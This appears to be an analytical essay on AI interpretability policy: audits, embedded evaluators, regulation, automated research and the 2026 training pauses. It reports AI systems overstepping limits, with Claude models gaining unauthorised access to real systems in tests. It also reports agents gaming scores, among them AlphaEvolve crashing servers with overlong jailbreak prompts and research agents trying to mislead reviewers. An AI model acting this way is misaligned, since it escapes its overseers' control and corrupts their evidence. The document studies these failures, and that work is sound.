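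The words "as appropriate" let a developer argue that a given evaluation doesn't call for activations. A developer can also do without outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, which is enough time to train a probe, but perhaps not to train a slower tool and learn when to distrust it. Once a model is on the market, Samwald and colleagues also want outsiders to have free access to it, to its chain of thought and to a version with the fewest safeguards, but they don't list activations.

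The code does link evidence to decisions. A company that signs it may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must tell the EU's AI Office whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. This comes closer than anything in Amodei's disclosure rule to the highest degree of adoption, in which a finding can change or stop a release. Because the code uses the term "state of the art", the duty can also grow without a new law. Apollo Research suggests that the EU issue guidelines on what access now counts as state of the art. Such guidelines seem to me the easiest legal route to white-box audits.

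American states have mostly started with disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, much as Amodei had suggested. He says Anthropic argued for a stronger law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits, but only from 2028. If models' time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold in 2027, before the first of those audits.

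A federal law could also replace some of these duties. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft, says it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. thezvi doesn't think the draft is clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

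Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledges are voluntary, so a company could drop them without breaking the law.

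### What developers have promised

Anthropic once made a firmer promise than any of these. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, committed it to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Calvin also complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

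In 2025, Amodei expected formal "brain scans" to be a key part of how Anthropic would test and deploy its most capable models. His 2027 target was only an aim in an essay, with no stated consequence for missing it. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap was more specific, but Anthropic retired the relevant goal in October 2026. A company can reasonably revise a research goal when it learns more, but this revision shows why a voluntary goal is a weak substitute for a duty: the company that may miss the deadline can also remove it.

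OpenAI's promises have been more about outside testing than about any particular tool. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's association, says that such assessments can complement a company's internal processes but do not replace them. This is fair, since employees know the systems best, but it leaves the final judgement with the company.

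### What an outside auditor would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. This level is the best that current practice offers, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for every frontier developer. The second level requires more confidential information and covers the whole company, and the paper recommends that the leading developers reach it soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

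Auditors need access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company makes decisions, and staff. Without talking to staff, an auditor who can see every activation may still not know that a team recently dropped an awkward test. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, and findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. For white-box work, a new round of training would be an obvious example of such a change.

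The usual objection to such access is security. Weights are a developer's most valuable secret, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. But auditors can read activations without taking a copy of the weights, for example by working on the company's computers. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material on site to a few auditors under strict nondisclosure agreements, or having an AI summarise it. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has begun to match each kind of access to the risks it creates and the controls that would reduce them. The problem looks manageable, because companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and possible buyers.

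Keeping auditors independent may be harder. An auditor who depends on a developer for fees has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, stopping companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers.

Auditors also need time with the right version of the model. The UK AI Security Institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration, which left the last check to OpenAI.

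### What became of the embedded evaluators?

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made the same promise. Two months later, both companies had let some evaluators in, but people disagreed about whether OpenAI had kept its word.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, is a more independent choice. By mid-October it had six people with employee-level access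 at Anthropic.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could still find serious problems in the areas they had time to reach, but they could not certify the rest.

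The evaluators also had to negotiate over what they could publish. Amodei had said they should report key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its talks. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it can comment on and approve the reports of new ones. The companies have a real concern about trade secrets, but the details that reveal how a model works may be the same ones that a reader needs to judge its risks.

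OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their tasks:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a wider study of monitors is still under discussion |
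| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's role is the most interesting for interpretability. Its researchers will use the company's tools on OpenAI's models during training, when a developer can still fix problems easily. This is the best public evidence so far that a frontier developer wants an outside company's white-box tools for its own models. But the findings go mainly to OpenAI's staff, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it does much less to give outsiders a reason to trust them, except where Goodfire publishes what it learns.

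The access falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

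Employees may be reluctant to talk to auditors in any case. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told reporters they thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but even if it is right, worried employees now have a reason to say less to auditors.

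### Would public money help?

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government make interpretability a strategic priority for federal research and support it with grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy useful tools. Federal agencies would also look for weaknesses in high-stakes AI systems together with developers and interpretability groups, who would then try to fix them. The argument for public funding is that companies tend to neglect research with no quick commercial return. This argument has grown stronger since the memo appeared, because the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards work that should be useful sooner.

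However, grants would not give academics access to closed models. The memo's third recommendation would put more pressure on developers, since agencies would prefer interpretable systems and count poor understanding of a model as a cost. Suppose one company offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency adds 15 per cent to the opaque bid for the risk, it would treat that bid as $11.5 million and choose the more interpretable system.

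It is hard to establish a basis for the 15 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists memo acknowledges that ranking companies' interpretability efforts is currently difficult. It suggests that NIST, the government's standards institute, could start developing measures. Until those exist, a seller with many labelled features but little understanding of its model could win the preference. It would be easier for an agency to require a white-box audit, because it can check whether a seller has had one without ranking companies.

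### Will customers pay for explanations?

Amodei gave a commercial reason to expect wider use. He wrote that some lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions because the law requires those decisions to be explainable. A developer that could explain its model's decisions would win this business, and he hoped Anthropic would gain an advantage in such industries.

The known customers want discoveries, and none of them is a lender. The Arc Institute, an early collaborator of Goodfire, used the company's tools to find biological concepts in a model trained on DNA, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) adds the Mayo Clinic and Prima Mente, whose model helped Goodfire identify a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease. These are the company's own claims.

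An OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its valuation in February, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report that draws on The Information. The talks took place in the summer, while OpenAI was investigating incidents caused by its models. Goodfire's leaders reportedly expected more long-term value from staying independent and selling to several developers. By comparison, Anthropic's investment in 2025 was $1 million, or 2 per cent of that funding round. If the report is accurate, a developer with a serious problem is willing to pay far more than the customers in Amodei's example are known to have paid.

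Lenders also have cheaper options, such as a simple scoring model in which every factor is visible, or a tool like SHAP, which estimates afterwards how much each piece of information contributed to a model's decision. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, warn that someone can rig a model so that SHAP credits harmless factors while the decision depends on a sensitive one, such as race. An applicant might then be told that her income was too low when that wasn't why she was rejected.

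A company can therefore want an explanation without needing it to be true. A bank mainly needs an explanation that its regulator accepts. It has little reason to pay for a search for a model's hidden goals, which would mostly benefit people outside the bank. Sengupta and colleagues hope that insurers and certifiers will want causal evidence of how a model works. Insurers might want it if they had to pay for damage the model caused, but they would first need to know that the evidence predicts losses.

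### Require a method or a result?

If a law required every frontier developer to train a sparse autoencoder on each new model and report what it found, an inspector could easily check compliance. But a developer could comply by training a small one on a single layer, looking through a few hundred features and reporting nothing alarming. It could also do excellent work, find a problem and release the model anyway. Sengupta and colleagues use the term "explanation theater" for convincing accounts that fail under scrutiny, and a law like this would give developers a continuing reason to produce them. The law would also become outdated quickly. A legislator in 2024 would probably have named sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's team had made a lower priority by March 2025.

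A law could instead set a performance standard. A regulator would plant hidden flaws in copies of a developer's model, and the developer's auditors would have to find, say, 80 per cent of them by any method they liked. This is much closer to what the public needs, and it would reward better tools. It would spread interpretability only if white-box tools helped auditors pass, which seems right, because using a more sophisticated tool that finds fewer flaws doesn't make anyone safer.

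But a developer could pass this test too without making its model safer. If the rule counted only the flaws found, auditors could report a flaw in every model. If the developer chose the flaws, it could choose easy ones. In AuditBench, the way researchers trained a flaw into the model strongly affected how easily the investigator found it. Auditors could also become good at finding the kinds of flaw that regulators tend to plant, but stay poor at finding those that arise by accident.

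A tool could also pass by luck. If the test used ten flawed models and required eight successes, a tool with a true success rate of only 60 per cent would pass about 17 per cent of the time. With three attempts on fresh sets of models, it would pass at least once about 42 per cent of the time. It would almost never pass a test that required 80 successes on 100 models, but that test would require training 100 flawed copies of a very expensive model.

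A better version would have an independent body choose the flaws and keep them secret. It would mix in models with no planted flaw, set a limit on false alarms and count every attempt. It would also need a rule for what happens when auditors find a real flaw in the model the developer wants to sell, because finding the flaw doesn't protect anyone if the developer releases the model unchanged.

No regulator could run this at full scale soon. In the meantime, I would require developers to give outside evaluators the same access as their own testers, which is the level Apollo recommends. Such a rule wouldn't have to specify a method or wait for a test that nobody has built. A developer could still technically comply by admitting six people for four weeks and giving them more material than they can read, but the evaluators could at least report how much they hadn't read.

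## Could automated research or a slower pace of development close the gap?

Automated research and slower development could each help, but neither has closed the gap. AI systems already do much of the routine work of interpretability, such as naming features and running experiments on circuits. But they also speed up capability research, and researchers still have only weak ways to check AI-written explanations. Slower development would give interpretability more time, but the companies that paused training in 2026 seem to have used the time mainly for security.

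### The work that AI systems already do

Researchers automated the labelling of features first, because there are too many to label by hand. If a person took two minutes to name each of the 30 million or so features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, the job would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a language model labels each feature from just ten passages. Nick Cammarata used a language model in a similar way to help interpret the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

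Newer systems also run experiments. InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), proposes a meaning for a feature, tests it and revises it based on the results.

Explaining a circuit is harder, because each component's job depends on the others. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 circuits. The circuits came from small networks built to carry out known programs, so the researchers knew what each component did. The agent inspected a component, guessed its function, then altered or disabled it to test the guess. The best of four language models chose the correct role, out of five, for 79 per cent of the components. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44 per cent.

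The agents usually made sensible guesses but often tested them poorly. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, yet only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code finished without an error. This was also an easy version of the task, since the circuits averaged about two components and the agents did not have to find them. On a more realistic circuit, which does arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of 10 components correctly.

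Probe design suits automation better, because a program can score every design. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from a plain attention probe, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and cut the test error from 3.53 to 2.53 per cent, which closed roughly half the gap to the best possible probe. The probe that the researchers designed and selected themselves had an error of 2.64 per cent, a difference well within the noise. Both probes used much the same solution, taking the highest score in a text instead of an average.

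The search still needed a lot of human work. The researchers built the scoring system, ran small trials, worked out why results on other tests lagged behind, and fixed computing bottlenecks before each larger run.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has automated more of the research process. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and posted the results for the others to build on.

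The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Improvement on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the chosen methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

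Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison between agents and people as a direct contest. The people had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which exaggerates their performance. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general capabilities, so the agents had little to beat. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, so they can be worth using even if their ideas are no better than people's.

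In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten failures, and the unfinished version had already had some alignment training.

Most of this work is not interpretability, because the agents had to change a model's behaviour but did not have to explain it. Some of their methods against jailbreaks did use an interpretability finding, that a direction in a model's activations governs whether it refuses a request. These methods edited that direction. Automated researchers could therefore also help put such findings into practice.

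The main limitation is that the agents need a benchmark, so they can't work on failures that nobody has noticed or learned to measure. Interpretability would be most valuable for those failures. Anthropic adds that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive further training.

### Will interpretability speed up more than capability?

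A simple model shows how much extra help interpretability would need. Suppose capability grows by *a* doublings a year and interpretability by *b*, and automation multiplies these rates by *u* and *v*. After *t* years, the ratio of interpretability to capability will have changed by a factor of

2^((*vb* − *ua*) × *t*)

Interpretability gains ground only if *vb* is greater than *ua*.

METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months, so *a* is 3. Nobody has measured *b*, but suppose interpretability doubles once a year. Without automation, the ratio would then fall to a quarter of its value every year.

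If automation doubles both rates, capability will double six times a year and interpretability twice. The ratio of interpretability to capability will fall to a sixteenth of its value each year, so speeding both up equally makes interpretability fall behind faster. At any given level of capability, interpretability will be as far along as it would have been without automation, but capability will reach that level in half the time, leaving legislators and auditors half as long to prepare.

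For interpretability to catch up, automation has to speed it up much more than it speeds up capability. With these values of *a* and *b*, *v* must be more than three times *u*. If *u* is 1.5 and *v* is 5, for example, capability will grow by 4.5 doublings a year and interpretability by 5, so the ratio of interpretability to capability will rise by about 41 per cent a year.

Anthropic saw no sustained twofold speed-up in its own work, while METR estimated the company's speed-up at about 1.9 times, and potentially 3. *v* would have to exceed 5.7 if *u* is 1.9, or 9 if *u* is 3. These thresholds are rough because *b* is a guess.

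Research may speed up only modestly even if AI does most of the work. If AI takes over four-fifths of a project but does that part only twice as fast as people did, the whole project will go about 1.7 times as fast. Developers' figures for how much research they have automated are therefore weak evidence of how much faster their research is going. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 20 of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But the academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier developers.

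There is also a reason to expect *v* to be smaller than *u*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that capability researchers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely put a model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to interpret indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry about their own agents. The agents can make hundreds of attempts when an experiment takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, in which case alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

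Some interpretability results are easier to check than others. An AI agent can quickly test whether a feature's label predicts the feature's activity, or whether a search finds a planted flaw, but it is harder to confirm that a model has no hidden goal. Automation will probably speed up the easily checked tasks first, and researchers could mistake this for progress on the whole problem.

Still, a developer partly chooses *v* when it decides how many agents and chips to give its interpretability team. An extra thousand chips would probably help a small team more than they would help the rest of the company.

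### Who checks an explanation that an AI wrote?

Nobody can read 30 million labels, but by checking a random sample of 400, people could estimate the share of wrong labels to within about five percentage points. They would not learn which of the unchecked labels were wrong, so researchers have another language model score the labels.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses several such scores, which catch different mistakes. In a detection test, a scoring model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. If a feature responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge but is labeled "bridges", the label will probably pass, because few of the random passages used for comparison mention any bridge. A clarity test is more likely to expose the mistake, because a model writes new passages to fit the label, and most of the bridges in them will not activate the feature. A faithfulness test checks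 whether the label matches how the studied model's text changes when researchers strengthen or remove the feature.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in these scores to how researchers set up the labelling and scoring. In one common set-up, a simple rule can score well without using the labels. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied a test called fuzzing, in which a model is given a label and a passage with some words marked, and predicts whether the marked words fit the label. Neuronpedia, a public library of features, had trimmed most of its positive examples to 17 tokens, with the feature most active on the ninth. Chen wrote a rule that ignored the label and answered yes whenever the ninth token was marked. On 500 features from GPT-2 small, the rule scored 0.979 and the language models scored 0.838, where guessing would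 score 0.5.

The exact figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia had not stored the marks and Chen had to reconstruct them. With randomly placed marks on the negative examples, the rule scores 0.880 and its lead is no longer statistically clear. The language models also don't seem to have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer.

Chen then removed the shortcut by using ordinary passages cut at random points. One scoring model's predictions correlated with the features' real activity at 0.331 when it saw the right labels, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. The labels therefore contain real information, although the predictions account for only about 11 per cent of the variation in activity. Chen recommends publishing every score beside the best score that a rule can get without reading the explanation. This takes little work and would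 make inflated scores much easier to spot.

Comparing an agent's answers with those of human experts has different problems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 analyse six circuits that people had already explained. It did fairly well, but it could recite the published explanation of at least one circuit without running any experiments. The experts' explanations could also be wrong. They had described one component as attending to the previous word, but it attended most strongly to that word in only 42 per cent of 150 passages.

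Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require an expert answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groupings of components were on average better than random ones but worse than the experts'. The swap can test whether two components are alike, but not whether a written description of what they do is true.

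Errors are more dangerous when they are hard to see. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training an agent to win human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. If copies of one model both write and check the explanations, they may share the same blind spots, and a hundred agreeing reports may provide little more evidence than one. People can make correlated mistakes too, but they differ more than copies of a model, which have the same weights and training data.

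Agents also exploit flaws in how they are scored. When Kramár and colleagues had AlphaEvolve search for prompts that would get past safeguards, it sometimes made the prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. The researchers noticed and changed the rule. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents proposed (2.4 per cent). In most of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. The agents were not trying hard to evade the monitor, which read their chains of thought, and more determined agents might be much harder to catch.

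Automated research works best where people can check an agent's findings without relying on its account. For example, they could search Claude Opus 4.6's training data to confirm why it had answered in Russian. People have no similar record to search when an agent reports that a model has no dangerous goals.

### Buying time with a lead over China

The other way to help interpretability is to reduce *a*. In his 2025 essay, Amodei argued that export controls on chips could create a "security buffer" by keeping democracies ahead of China in AI. They could then use part of this lead to make interpretability more reliable before building the most powerful systems. He thought well-enforced controls could provide a lead of one or two years, which might decide whether the "MRI for AI" worked in time. As evidence of what a year can achieve, he noted that a year earlier nobody could trace a model's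 thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it.

His own forecasts have powerful AI arriving three to nine years before the scan, so a one- or two-year buffer would still leave a gap of at least one year. The buffer could help anyway, since partly developed tools are better than none.

For a lead to help interpretability, the companies that hold it must also slow down. Amodei expected that without export controls, the United States and China would reach powerful AI at the same time, making any slowdown essentially impossible. But in a footnote he doubted that even companies within democratic countries would slow down, and compared attempting a slowdown to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe". He thought truly compelling evidence of danger, perhaps from interpretability, might just make a slowdown possible.

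By 2026, the case for slowing down had become prominent. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Amodei called for an extra year or two. Some companies had already paused by then, in response to their models' behavior rather than to interpretability findings.

### What the 2026 pauses were for

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work for those two weeks, it would have missed only about 8 per cent growth in time horizon, assuming that time horizon doubles every four months.

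Little of the time seems to have gone to interpretability. Anthropic said it paused training to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company had also moved researchers from the early stages of training to safeguards and security. Gizmodo quotes it as saying that this wider security effort took priority over "other work (including research) where necessary". If interpretability researchers were among those affected, the effort reduced *b* as well as *a*.

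OpenAI's account is slightly more encouraging. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first, while many other workloads were on hold until security was stronger. This may have let interpretability researchers start before their colleagues, but OpenAI doesn't discuss them separately. It also expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, which requires no access to activations.

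The companies had good reasons for these priorities, since understanding features better would not have fixed a sandbox vulnerability that week. But the incidents also revealed a problem that security can't fix, as Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It responded by adding tests for these behaviours, which should catch them next time but may miss unfamiliar ones.

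### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is competition. A developer that stops alone loses customers and influence, while the frontier advances almost as fast. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said that "holding a model back is expensive", because frontier developers need to keep raising billions of dollars and show investors growing revenue. To address this, Anthropic wants the industry to adopt "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", so that developers would share the losses from slowing down. No such mechanism exists yet, and it would also have to cover models that companies use only internally.

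A slowdown could also delay the AI systems that would help with interpretability. If today's agents are too unreliable to test a circuit properly but next year's would be reliable enough, stopping capability research would keep *v* low. This objection is weaker for tasks that current models can already do, such as labelling features and designing probes. It also assumes that better agents would help interpretability more than they would help develop the next generation of models, and nothing in the two-rate model supports that assumption.

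Researchers also disagree on where to stop. Field and colleagues' interviewees were split on whether governments should set "red lines" for AI research, although almost all favoured more transparency. A rule could be too loose to have any effect, or so strict that companies would hide their progress.

These objections apply most strongly to a long halt by one company. A shorter, coordinated slowdown would avoid much of the competitive disadvantage, but it would help interpretability only if developers kept their researchers working on it and gave them chips that capability research would otherwise have used. Developers could also make understanding their models a condition for resuming development. After an incident, for example, a developer might have to explain why the model acted as it did, and show that the explanation predicts its behaviour in new situations, before training a more capable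 model.
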